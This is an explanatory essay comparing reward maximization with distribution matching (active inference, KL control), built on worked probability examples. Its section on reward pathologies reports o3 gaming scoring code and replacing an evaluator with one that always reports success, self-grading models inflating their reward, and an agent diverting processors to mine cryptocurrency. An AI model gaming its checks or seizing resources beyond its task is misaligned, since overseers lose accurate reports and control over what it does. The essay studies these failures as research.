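# Can agents that match a target distribution hold stable goals and avoid the failures of reward maximization?

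## Reward, target distributions and what a stable goal is

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes. Most formal accounts express an agent's goal as a quantity, usually reward or utility, that the agent acts to maximize. A smaller family of accounts instead uses a target distribution, which specifies how probable each possible outcome should be. The agent then acts so that outcomes occur with those probabilities. The best-known of these accounts is active inference, which grew out of neuroscience. Another is KL control, which comes from engineering.

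Reward maximizers fail in several well-documented ways, and some researchers hope that agents that match a target distribution would avoid these failures. To judge whether that hope is justified, we need some elementary probability, a description of the failures, and a careful definition of "stable goal".

### Reward and expected utility

Reinforcement learning is machine learning that trains agents by reward. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) uses the definition from the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in which the agent learns which action to take in which situation so as to maximize a numerical reward signal. This definition rests on the reward hypothesis, the assumption that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of such a signal.

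Expected reward is the sum of the possible rewards, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a heating controller earns 1 point for each hour a room is mild and half a point for each hour it is cool or warm. Plan A makes the room mild with probability 0.8 and cool with probability 0.2, so its expected reward is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 points an hour. Plan B makes the room mild with probability 0.5 and cool or warm otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.75 points an hour. A maximizer chooses plan A. Expected utility theory applies the same calculation to utilities, which are numbers for how much the agent values each outcome, whether or not it receives a signal that the outcome occurred.

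No score counts as enough in this calculation. If a third plan earned 0.91 points, the controller would switch to it, whatever else that plan did to the house.

### Distributions, entropy and KL divergence

A probability distribution assigns every possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The outcomes can be single observations, states of the world or whole histories. If the owner wants the room mild half of the time, cool a quarter of the time and warm a quarter of the time, the target distribution is ½, ¼, ¼. The actual distribution gives the probability of each outcome, given how the agent behaves. Both terms come from *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020).

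An outcome's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability under a stated model or target, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Under the owner's target, a mild hour has a surprisal of 1 bit and a cool hour has 2 bits. A certain outcome has zero surprisal, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average surprisal of the outcomes under their own distribution. For the owner's target, this is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. A room that is always mild has zero entropy.

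KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) compares two distributions. Write p for the actual distribution and τ for the target:

KL(p ‖ τ) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / τ(x)]

For each outcome x, we take the log of the ratio of actual to target probability, then average these logs under the actual distribution. If the room is actually mild a quarter of the time, cool half the time and warm a quarter of the time, this average is ¼ × (−1) + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.25 bits.

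| Actual behaviour of the room | Mild | Cool | Warm | Entropy | KL divergence from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always mild | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Mostly cool | ¼ | ½ | ¼ | 1.5 bits | 0.25 bits |
| As the owner wants | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | 1.5 bits | 0 bits |

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Its value depends on the order in which they are compared. For the always-mild room, the divergence from the actual distribution to the target is 1 bit, but the divergence from the target to the actual distribution is infinite, because the target gives some probability to cool hours and the room never has any. An agent with a matching objective minimizes the divergence from the actual distribution to the target.

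### How reward maximization goes wrong

A reward pathology is a failure caused by maximization itself. The most familiar one is exploiting errors in the reward. A reward is only a measure of what the designer wants, so Goodhart's law applies to it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) quotes Marilyn Strathern's wording of the law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

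METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a clear case of reward hacking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program. o3 submitted code that found the correct answer the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and kept the software from timing the run properly. When asked afterwards whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. It reward hacked in 0.7% of runs across one large suite of tasks, but in every run of one research task from another suite, perhaps because it could read the whole scoring function there. METR adds that o3 received no reward during these tests, so the behaviour is evidence of a habit from training.

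Later work fits that reading. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) blocked every way the answer to a coding problem could leak, but nearly every model still looked for it, mostly on the hardest problems. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two sibling models from DeepSeek on identical tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports exploitation rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, the sibling with additional reinforcement learning. The gap is large but comes from a single model family. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) goes further and treats reward hacking as a structural consequence of optimizing proxy objectives with capable models. If that is right, designing rewards more carefully would make reward hacking rarer but not eliminate it, which is a reason to consider a different kind of objective.

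Wireheading means satisfying an objective by controlling the signal that measures it, without changing the world. The term goes back to 1954 experiments by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected natural rewards such as food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, the agent exploits a badly chosen measure that works as built, whereas a wireheading agent interferes with the measurement. The distinction is not always sharp in practice, but o3 was wireheading when, in another of METR's tasks, it replaced the evaluator with one that always reported success.

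The argument that a maximizer will wirehead if it can is short. Let rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose honest work earns at most r per step on average, with r below 1, and some action always sets the reward to 1. Then repeating that action earns at least 1 − r more per step on average than honest work, however much weight the agent gives to the future. Africa and Ting tested this by training two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to grade their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, Llama's reward on a summarizing task climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external reward, both figures were about 0.20. In a control condition where the model's grade had no effect, it still overrated its summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade served as the reward, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. The experiment also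 gave the models direct control over their reward, so it doesn't show how readily a model would find a way to control its reward on its own.

The remaining failure is seeking resources without limit. Money, energy and computing power help with almost any goal, so writers on AI risk call acquiring them a convergent instrumental goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats a standard example: an agent that only calculates digits of π would still have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, since they would let it calculate more digits. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalized the claim in decision theory and found some truth in it but perhaps little predictive value. One cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing its final goals. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute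 power.

Actual cases are harder to interpret than the π example. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that during the reinforcement learning of ROME, a language-model agent for software work, the agent diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency without being prompted to. The paper calls this an instrumental side effect, but the assigned tasks did not require mining, so the episode is better evidence of an agent acquiring resources unprompted than of one reasoning from its goal to the means.

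### Where matching accounts came from

Matching accounts descend from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback that Norbert Wiener named in 1948. Wiener and the psychiatrist Ross Ashby studied how organisms and machines keep quantities such as body temperature within bounds despite disturbances. In the late 2000s, Emanuel Todorov and Hilbert Kappen developed KL control, in which the controller minimizes the KL divergence between the behaviour it produces and a target. According to Hafner and colleagues, Kappen's version builds the target from rewards alone, while Todorov's also includes the passive dynamics, meaning how the system would behave without control.

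Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, started from the theory of perception. In the early 2000s he modelled the visual system as continually improving its guesses about the hidden causes of its inputs, and over the next decade he extended the model to action and then to living things in general. The free energy principle is the claim that one can describe any system that persists as minimizing variational free energy, an upper bound on the surprisal of its sensory states. If o is an observation, s its hidden causes and Q(s) the system's beliefs about those causes, then the free energy is F = KL(Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)) − log P(o). The last term is the surprisal of the observation. The KL term is never negative, so F is never below the surprisal, and it approaches the surprisal as Q(s) approaches P(s | o). Being out of water, for example, has high surprisal for a fish, and fish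 that survive are rarely out of water. Critics dispute whether the principle can be tested at this level of generality.

Active inference is a family of agent models that the principle inspired. The agent has a generative model, a set of probabilities that connect hidden states of the world with observations, and its goal enters as a further distribution, the preference distribution. For *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), having a goal simply means putting more probability on some states than on others. The agent scores each plan by expected free energy, which combines how well the predicted outcomes fit the preferred ones with how much information the plan should yield. Reward loses its special position. Sajid and colleagues treat it as one more observation, which a given agent may or may not prefer. Millidge, Seth and Buckley put the contrast in a sentence: reinforcement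 learners maximize the sum of rewards, and active inference agents maximize the evidence for a biased generative model, one tilted towards what the agent prefers. (That is strictly a maximizing formula, and matching a distribution is not always the same thing.)

Hafner, Friston and colleagues later combined these strands in one objective, KL(p ‖ τ), over everything the agent senses, believes and does. The agent can lower this divergence by revising its beliefs to fit the world or by acting to make the world fit its beliefs. The target τ encodes both the agent's model of the world and its preferences.

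### What "stable goal" can mean

In one sense, a goal is stable if the target distribution does not change as the agent learns. The opposite is goal drift. Drift is a concern here because τ serves as both model and goal, and a model should change with experience while a goal, on most views, should not. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* notes that designers generally have to specify the preference distribution in advance. Sajid and colleagues, however, consider it an advantage that an agent can learn its preferences by finding out which outcomes it can achieve and coming to prefer them. They add that such an agent may settle in a niche that, to a reinforcement learner, appears to minimize reward. Some changes to the target distribution are harmless by design. In a pointing task described in *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024), for example, the preference moves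 to a new target once the user has selected the old one.

The phrase is used more loosely for language models. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluates goal drift in language-model agents using a simulated stock-trading task in which making profits competes with cutting emissions. Every agent drifted from its assigned goal under adversarial pressure. But the pressure came through the models' input text, without any retraining, so this is drift in behaviour, which may or may not involve a change in any underlying target.

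Stability can also mean keeping to a plan. An agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out its plan at each later step because the plan still looks best by its own standard. Someone who sets an alarm for six and switches it off at six, still convinced that getting up early is worthwhile, abandons the plan without giving up the goal. An artificial agent with a fixed target can do the same if its way of scoring plans ranks them differently as time passes.

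A goal can also be stable in the sense that the agent does not satisfy it by tampering with how it is measured. Suppose the heating controller's target is a distribution of thermometer readings, and the controller can warm the thermometer directly. It could then produce mild readings half of the time and cool and warm readings a quarter of the time each while the house is freezing. The KL divergence from the target would be zero. The goal would be unstable in this sense, even though the target had not drifted and the controller had stuck to its plan.

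Stability is not good in itself. *Institutional AI* lists goal-content integrity, the preservation of one's current goals, among the things almost any capable agent has reason to pursue. Even a reward maximizer with a badly chosen reward might preserve its goal very well.

### The hope

The argument for matching is that a controller with the owner's target can finish its task, as the zero in the last row of the table shows. The point-scoring controller would make the room mild in every hour if it could, but doing so would leave the matching controller one bit short of its target. Sajid and colleagues make the general point that maximizing reward implies trying to spend all one's time in the most rewarding state, whereas matching a distribution means spending time on outcomes in proportion to their prior probability. A matching agent should therefore have no reason to push anything to an extreme.

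Some proponents expect these designs to make agents safer. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) claims that encoding an agent's goals in its world model makes its decisions safe and explainable. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025) claims that the drive to minimize surprise promotes corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction. Neither claim follows from the goal having a finishing point. An agent whose model gives correction a low probability would, on the face of it, find correction surprising.

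"Finished" also needs some qualification. The actual distribution includes future outcomes, so the agent has to keep acting to maintain the match. Hafner and colleagues point out that the environment may make the preferred distribution unreachable, in which case the gap never closes and the agent may always have something left to improve. Sajid and colleagues concede that the contrast with reward is in one sense false, since one can read a reward function as the logarithm of a preference and vice versa. There is also an old objection that an agent trying to avoid surprise could finish too easily, by shutting itself in a dark room.

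Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue for bounded goals from biology, without using KL divergence. Organisms need food and heat, but too much of either harms them, so a homeostatic goal gives an agent nothing to maximize without bound. They then tested two older language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple tasks lasting 100 steps, including one that required holding two quantities near their set levels while random changes moved both. The models often did well for tens of steps. Then, in many trials, they slid into patterns such as attending to one quantity and neglecting the other, or driving a number far past its useful range, although the rewards they saw at each step penalized this behavior. These results show that a bounded goal stated in a prompt can fail, but they don't test distribution matching, because neither model was minimizing a divergence from a target distribution.

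## Matching a distribution and maximizing its probability

An agent can try to match a target distribution, or it can maximize, acting so that outcomes are, on average, as probable as possible under the target. *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) calls these divergence and evidence objectives and shows that they differ by one term, the entropy of the agent's future observations.

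### The entropy term

Let o be a future observation, with actual probability p(o) and target probability τ(o), and let E mean the average under the actual distribution.

Maximizing: choose the actions with the highest E[log τ(o)]

Matching: choose the actions with the lowest KL(p ‖ τ)

The log of a ratio is a difference of logs, so the KL divergence splits in two:

KL(p ‖ τ) = E[log p(o)] − E[log τ(o)]

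The first term on the right is minus the entropy of the actual distribution, H(p). The second contains the maximizer's score. Changing the signs gives

−KL(p ‖ τ) = E[log τ(o)] + H(p)

A matching agent therefore pursues the maximizing objective plus a reward for entropy, so a maximizer can be described as fitting the target with a penalty on entropy.

If the heated room is always mild, the average log probability under the owner's target is −1 bit and the entropy is zero, for a total of −1 bit. If the room follows the owner's mixture, the average log probability is −1.5 bits, but the entropy is 1.5 bits, so the total is zero. A maximizer compares only the average log probabilities, so it keeps the room mild.

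Millidge and colleagues illustrated the difference with a two-peaked target, made by adding two bell curves (Gaussian distributions), one centred on 1 with a variance of 1 and the other centred on 4 with a variance of 0.4. They then fitted another distribution, also made of two bell curves, under each objective in turn. It matched the target almost exactly under the matching objective, but collapsed into an extremely sharp spike at the target's highest point under the maximizing objective. The simulation has no environment or actions, and the fitted distribution could take the target's exact shape, so the results show what each objective favours when neither an environment nor a limited range of shapes constrains the outcome.

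In the doctoral thesis *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Millidge (2021) notes that matching a target distribution and maximizing probability under it differ mainly when the target is broad. When nearly all the target probability lies on one outcome, the two objectives lead to nearly the same behaviour.

### A target of 90 to 10

Suppose a delivery robot's target gives probability 0.9 to a parcel arriving intact and 0.1 to it arriving broken, and the robot fully controls which happens. The table uses natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits).

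| Chance that a parcel arrives intact | Average log probability under the target | Entropy | KL divergence from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | −0.127 | 0.056 | 0.071 |
| 0.9 | −0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |

If q is the chance that a parcel arrives intact, the maximizer's score is q log 0.9 + (1 − q) log 0.1. This score rises linearly with q, so the maximizer chooses q = 1 and delivers every parcel intact. The matcher's divergence reaches zero only at q = 0.9, so a matching robot will deliberately break one parcel in ten even if it could deliver them all safely.

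The divergence falls most steeply near certainty, because entropy rises infinitely steeply at the point where a certain outcome becomes uncertain. Allowing a 1% chance of breakage already removes about a third of the divergence. A matcher with full control will therefore never rule out broken parcels unless the target gives them a probability of exactly zero.

Whether this is absurd depends on what the 0.1 represents. An owner who likes a cool room a quarter of the time wants the agent to make it cool that often. A delivery company's 0.1 is more likely to be a forecast of breakage, or the most it would tolerate, but the KL divergence is the same whether the number is a forecast, a limit or a preference.

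Matching also depends on whether the target covers single outcomes or whole histories. Suppose it covers runs of ten deliveries and treats them as independent, each with a 10% chance of breakage. A robot that always breaks only the tenth parcel breaks 10% of parcels, but its divergence from the target is 3.25 nats, compared with 1.05 for a robot that never breaks anything. This is because it always produces the same history, and that history is improbable under the target. A perfect match requires random breakage, with no broken parcels in about 35% of runs.

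### Probability matching in human choice

People sometimes behave in a similar way. In a common laboratory task, a person chooses repeatedly between an option that pays out 90% of the time and one that pays out 10%. Someone who always picks the better option wins 90% of the rounds. Many people pick the worse option in about 10% of rounds, which lowers their win rate to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Psychologists call this probability matching, and many have regarded it as irrational because people who do it have evidently learned the odds.

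Millidge and colleagues argue that we should expect probability matching from an agent that minimizes a divergence. On their account, matching earns slightly less reward when the odds are fixed, but the extra exploration may make up for the loss when the odds change or the task has a hidden structure to discover.

However, the theory predicts probability matching only if the target is a distribution over the choices themselves, with each option's share equal to its chance of paying out. The theory gives no independent reason why people would have that target. If the target were instead a 0.9 chance of winning and a 0.1 chance of losing, always picking the better option would match it exactly, and a person who spread their choices would win too rarely. Earlier researchers had suggested that people who match probabilities are looking for patterns or expecting the odds to change, and a maximizer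 that distrusted the stated odds could do the same. Millidge and colleagues ran no experiment on people, and they call for research into which objective, if either, people follow.

### The joint objective

Millidge and colleagues also trace curiosity to the entropy reward. If observations depend on hidden states of the world, their entropy has two parts. One is information gain, which is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state from an observation. The other is the randomness that would remain in the observation even if the agent knew the state. Maximizing the sum therefore encourages the agent to seek noise as well as information.

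Suppose a heating controller assigns equal probability to a window being open or shut. It can read a working sensor, whose light is red if the window is open and green if it is shut, or a broken sensor, whose light is red or green at random with equal probability. If the target distribution is half red and half green, both sensors match it. An objective that only requires observations to match the target therefore gives the controller no reason to prefer the working sensor.

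Hafner and colleagues avoid this problem by including more than observations in the divergence. Let x be the whole sequence of sensory inputs. Let z be the latents, meaning the other random quantities in the system, such as the agent's estimates of hidden states, the parameters of its model and its actions. The actual distribution p(x, z) describes how inputs and latents occur together. The environment determines part of it, and the agent determines the rest by adjusting its beliefs and its policy (its rule for choosing actions). The target τ(x, z) specifies how probable each combination should be, and the agent minimizes

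KL(p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z))

One can write a joint probability as the probability of z times the probability of x given z, or the other way round. Using one form for the actual distribution and the other for the target gives

KL(p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z)) = E[KL(p(x | z) ‖ τ(x))] − E[log τ(z | x) − log p(z)]

The first term on the right measures how far the inputs are from the preferred inputs. The second compares what the target's model infers about the latents from the inputs with what the agent believed beforehand. This information term is a lower bound on the mutual information between inputs and latents, the average amount that each reveals about the other. A better model of how the two are related makes the bound tighter. To lower the joint divergence, the agent has to bring its inputs closer to the preferred ones, make them more informative, or both.

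In the window example, suppose the joint target gives 0.49 each to the pairs red–open and green–shut, and 0.01 each to the mismatched pairs. The joint divergence is 0.02 nats for the working sensor and 1.27 for the broken one. The controller now has a reason to consult the working sensor, because the target links the colour of the light to the state of the window. If a target treats inputs and latents as independent, the incentive to gather information disappears. Hafner and colleagues include maximum entropy reinforcement learning, a widely used method that explores by randomizing its actions, among the methods with such targets.

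The agent can't change past inputs, so it can only adjust its beliefs about them, and for these inputs the divergence reduces to variational free energy up to a constant. It can affect future inputs, so it chooses actions using the preference and information terms. The paper reports no experiments. It shows that many existing methods are special cases of its framework, which supports using the framework to classify objectives but doesn't show that an agent built directly on the joint divergence would perform well.

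### Expected free energy

Standard active inference does not minimize this joint divergence. It scores each plan by expected free energy, which *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) presents as the sum of risk and ambiguity:

G = KL(p(s) ‖ τ(s)) + E[H(o | s)]

Here p(s) is the distribution of hidden states that the agent predicts under the plan, and τ(s) is the distribution it prefers. Risk is the KL divergence between them. Ambiguity is the entropy that observations would still have if the agent knew the state, averaged over the predicted states. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) describes the formula as KL control with an added ambiguity term. The formula is still used. In a foraging model from *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), the ambiguity term draws the agent towards food locations, where it can best resolve its uncertainty about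 the environment.

There is also a version in which risk compares predicted and preferred observations. The ambiguity then cancels part of the entropy inside the risk, which leaves

G = −E[log τ(o)] − information gain

G is the maximizing objective plus a bonus for information, with the sign reversed because the agent minimizes it. A matching agent gets credit for all the entropy in its observations, whereas an active inference agent gets credit only for the part that informs it about hidden states.

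Suppose the delivery robot's target is for a scanner to report 90% of parcels as intact and 10% as broken.

| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive slowly: no parcel breaks and the scanner is accurate | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Drive fast: one parcel in ten breaks and the scanner is accurate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive slowly with a faulty scanner: no parcel breaks, but one report in ten is wrong at random | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

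Pure matching rates the last two plans equally, at zero. The active inference agent rates the fast plan best and the faulty scanner worst. Expected free energy behaves like the matching objective when the variety comes from the world and the agent can observe it, and like the maximizing objective when the variety is sensor noise.

Even then, typical implementations turn the scores into probabilities rather than always taking the plan with the best score. If nothing else favours one plan over another, each plan's probability is proportional to exp(−G). Given only the slow and fast plans with the accurate scanner, the robot would drive fast about 53% of the time and break about 5% of its parcels, compared with zero for the maximizer and 10% for the matcher.

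Hafner and colleagues describe the gap between active inference and matching differently. By their definition, the joint divergence equals expected free energy minus the entropy of the inputs. An active inference agent with nothing left to learn would therefore settle on the single input most probable under its model, while a matching agent would keep sampling the whole preferred range. They add that an agent in a complex environment is unlikely ever to learn everything.

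The size of the gap depends on which quantity is called expected free energy. Hafner and colleagues' version equals the joint divergence plus the input entropy. Risk plus ambiguity equals the joint divergence plus the ambiguity, provided the target and the agent's predictions share the same model of the sensors. Millidge's thesis calls Hafner and colleagues' version the free energy of the future and argues that it is the more natural extension of variational free energy to future events. Minimizing it discourages information gain. Subtracting information gain from it gives the usual expected free energy, so on Millidge's account the curiosity of active inference agents is built in and does not follow from the idea that agents minimize free energy.

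In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) found one definition that yields all four formulas in common use, but nobody has yet justified it. It also requires an agent's preferences over observations to be compatible with its model of its sensors. For example, if a scanner misreads 5% of intact parcels and 5% of broken ones, it can report "intact" at most 95% of the time, so the agent can't have a target of 99% "intact" reports. A different definition has a known justification but yields only two of the four formulas, one of which is risk over states plus ambiguity.

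*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2026) drops expected free energy. Kenny points out that the usual derivation relies on two approximations that together make states and observations independent. Observations would then carry no information about states, so the information gain, which is the formula's main attraction, would be zero. Kenny's agent instead treats future states and observations as unknowns to infer, alongside the hidden causes of its past observations, and minimizes one KL divergence over all of them. This divergence is the variational free energy for past observations and, for the future, the divergence of the predicted states from those in the agent's model.

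To plan, the agent can calculate how far the states predicted under each plan diverge from a preference distribution, then carry out the plan with the smallest divergence. This is matching over states, without an ambiguity penalty. If the robot's preferences were 0.9 for intact parcels and 0.1 for broken ones, it would drive fast, and a faulty scanner would not affect how it ranked the plans. One practical advantage is that standard algorithms for minimizing a KL divergence lower it with every update. According to Kenny, expected free energy has no such guarantee under any definition. Kenny's divergence differs from an expected free energy by the entropy of future observations, which may guard against overconfident predictions, but Kenny leaves that to be tested by experiment.

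### Unreachable targets, zeros and the direction of KL

An agent often cannot produce the distribution it aims for. In the simplest case, some outcomes are unavailable. Kenny shows that the best match then keeps the available outcomes in their original proportions and scales their probabilities up to add to 1. If the weather is too hot for the room to be cool, the best match to the owner's target of ½ mild, ¼ cool and ¼ warm is ⅔ mild and ⅓ warm. The smallest possible divergence is minus the log of the total target probability of the available outcomes, which here is −log ¾, or 0.42 bits. Once the agent reaches that minimum, it has nothing further to gain.

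In other cases every outcome is possible, but the agent cannot make one of them common enough to match the target. Suppose the robot's best driving delivers only 80% of parcels intact. Its divergence from the 90/10 target is 0.044 nats, and every improvement in its driving lowers the divergence until 90% of parcels arrive intact. Below that level, a matcher and a maximizer both favor better driving. If the designer had set the target at 99.9% and the robot could never do better than 99%, it would always have a reason to improve its driving.

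A target probability of zero works as an absolute prohibition. If a plan gives any probability to an outcome that the target gives none, the ratio inside the logarithm is infinite, and so is the divergence. When every available plan carries some risk of the outcome, however tiny, they all have infinite divergence and the agent cannot rank them. If the target probability is very small but not zero, the logarithm keeps the penalty for rare outcomes fairly low. For example, if the target gives breakage one chance in a million and a plan breaks 1% of parcels, the divergence is only 0.08 nats, which is less than the 0.105 nats that the robot with the 90/10 target incurs for never breaking anything.

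All of this assumes that the agent averages under the actual distribution. The reverse divergence, KL(τ ‖ p), averages under the target. By this measure, a robot that delivers every parcel intact has an infinite divergence, like the always-mild room, whereas one that delivers 99% intact has a divergence of 0.14 nats. But the reverse divergence enforces prohibitions only weakly. Suppose there is a third outcome, a fire, with a target probability of zero, and the robot starts a fire in 1% of its deliveries and otherwise keeps to the 90/10 split. KL(p ‖ τ) is then infinite, while KL(τ ‖ p) is 0.01 nats.

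Statisticians choose between the two directions partly for convenience. Averaging under the target suits a target that is a set of training data, and averaging under the approximating distribution suits one that is too complicated to calculate with. Kenny suggests that a planning agent could use the reversed direction because it takes much less computation when the preference distribution is simple. But the example of the fire shows that reversing the direction also turns a zero in the target from an absolute prohibition into a mild discouragement.

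## Whether matching is reward maximization in other terms

With some qualifications, every reward corresponds to a target distribution and every target distribution corresponds to a reward. To conclude that an agent that matches a target is maximizing the corresponding reward, and that the two kinds of agent differ only in notation, we need a further premise about what counts as a reward. Even a robot that breaks one parcel in ten on purpose, which does not look like a reward maximizer, would then be one.

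### From a reward to a target and back

The conversion starts from a base distribution p₀, which describes some reference behaviour, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing. Given a reward r(x) for each outcome and a positive number b, the target is

τ(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/b) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Outcomes with higher rewards become more probable than they were under the base, and a smaller b makes the target sharper. Suppose half of all parcels would break if the robot took no care, and an intact parcel earns 1 point while a broken one earns nothing. With b = 1, the target has 73% of parcels intact. With b = 0.455 it is the 90/10 target, and with b = 0.1 it has more than 99.99% of parcels intact.

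Solving the same equation for the reward gives

r(x) = b log [τ(x) / p₀(x)]

plus a constant that makes no difference to the agent's choices. The reward depends on the base as well as the target. If half of all parcels would break anyway, the 90/10 target yields a higher reward for an intact parcel. If one in ten would break anyway, both outcomes earn zero. If only one in a hundred would break, the broken parcel earns more, by about 2.4b. All three rewards come from one target, so nobody can tell from a target alone which outcomes the agent is supposed to favour.

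To compare the two objectives, we put the formula for τ into the KL divergence and average under the actual distribution p:

KL(p ‖ τ) = KL(p ‖ p₀) − E[r]/b + log Z

Multiplying by −b and rearranging gives

E[r] − b KL(p ‖ p₀) = b log Z − b KL(p ‖ τ)

The agent's behaviour doesn't affect b log Z, so an agent that matches τ is maximizing expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the base. The same identity describes a common way of training language models, with the pretrained model as the base. When the base is uniform, the penalty amounts to an entropy bonus. Hafner and colleagues use this case when they write the target for reinforcement learning as exp(r)/Z.

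In the parcel example with b = 0.455, delivering everything intact earns 1 point minus a KL penalty of 0.32, or 0.68. Delivering 90% intact earns 0.9 minus 0.17, or 0.73. Without the penalty, the robot would deliver everything intact. The claim that matching is reward maximization therefore assumes that reward minus a KL penalty still counts as reward.

### KL control

In Todorov's form of KL control, the base is the passive dynamics p₀(x′ | x), the probability of moving from state x to state x′ without control. The controller substitutes probabilities of its own, p(x′ | x). At each step it pays a task cost c(x′), which is a negative reward, plus the KL divergence of its own probabilities from the passive ones. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the average divergences at the separate steps add up to the divergence between the two distributions over whole histories. The expected total cost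 is therefore

E[Σ c] + KL(p ‖ p₀) = KL(p ‖ τ) − log Z

where the target probability of a history is its passive probability times exp(−Σ c), divided by Z. Minimizing the cost and matching the target are the same problem.

One attraction of this set-up is that the problem becomes easier to solve. Let v(x) be the lowest expected cost from state x onwards, and let z(x) = exp(−v(x)). Then

z(x) = Σ p₀(x′ | x) exp(−c(x′)) z(x′)

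where the sum runs over the possible next states. This equation is linear in z, so ordinary linear algebra solves it, whereas most control problems require a search over actions in every state. The best controller then moves to x′ with a probability proportional to p₀(x′ | x) exp(−c(x′)) z(x′).

KL control gets its linear equation by making two strong assumptions about the agent. The first is that the agent can choose any probabilities for the next state, provided it never makes a move that the passive dynamics rule out. A real robot has a limited set of actions, so it may only be able to get near the target, and the linear equation no longer applies. The second is that the penalty for effort is exactly the KL divergence. For a motor whose position varies randomly along a bell curve with variance σ², the penalty for pushing the average position by u is then u²/(2σ²). The same push has a smaller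 penalty in a noisier system, although the motor may not use less electricity.

### When active inference maximizes reward

Active inference has no explicit penalty for leaving a base, but its risk term is a KL divergence, which raises the question of when its agents maximize reward. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) answers this for agents that know how their actions change the world and which states earn reward. The agents' target is proportional to exp(βR), where R is the reward of a state and β plays the role of 1/b. As β grows, the target concentrates on the states with the highest reward.

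They prove that in this limit, the action sequence with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie, the agent picks the one that leaves future states most varied. They take the limit by following the agent's choice as β grows, rather than by starting from the limiting target. That target gives every state except the best zero probability, so an agent using it could not rank sequences that carry some risk of missing the best states.

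However, the best fixed sequence of actions is often worse than a rule that adapts to what the agent observes. Suppose one road takes the delivery robot at random to the north or south gate of a depot. To deliver the parcel, it has to turn left at the north gate and right at the south gate. A sequence chosen in advance succeeds half the time, while a robot that waits to see the gate always succeeds. If a second road leads to success 80% of the time whatever the robot does next, a planner that compares only fixed sequences will take the second road, while one that also considers adaptive rules will take the first.

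Standard active inference compares fixed sequences of actions, so Da Costa and colleagues show that it maximizes reward when it plans one step ahead, but not in general beyond that. A newer version, sophisticated inference, works backwards from the last step and assumes that the agent will choose well in whatever state it reaches. In the limit, this is backward induction, the classic method for finding reward-maximizing decisions, and it is optimal over any finite number of steps. These results also hold in worlds that the agent observes only partly, as long as it infers the hidden states exactly. Practical versions of sophisticated inference generally infer these states only approximately, so the reward they collect depends on how accurate their inferences are.

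With an ordinary, finite β, whether the agent maximizes reward or matches the target depends on how it turns scores into actions. Suppose the target is 90% intact parcels and 10% broken ones, and the robot has two actions, one that always delivers a parcel intact and one that always breaks it. Their expected free energies (G) are 0.105 and 2.303. The agent scores each action separately, so it gets no credit for mixing them. If it always takes the action with the lowest score, it never breaks a parcel. If it instead samples actions in proportion to exp(−G), it takes them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, which match the target.

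### Utility as description length

johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, reached the reward-to-target correspondence through data compression. (The name is the online handle of John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment.) An efficient code uses short descriptions for probable outcomes, and in a code designed for τ, outcome x takes −log τ(x) bits. If τ is proportional to exp(a·u(x)), where u is utility and a is any positive number, then maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the average number of bits needed to describe the world in that code. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* then splits this average into the entropy of the actual distribution and its KL divergence from τ, the same split that separates the two objectives in the previous section. If a utility maximizer cannot change the entropy, only the KL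 divergence is left, and the maximizer is a matcher.

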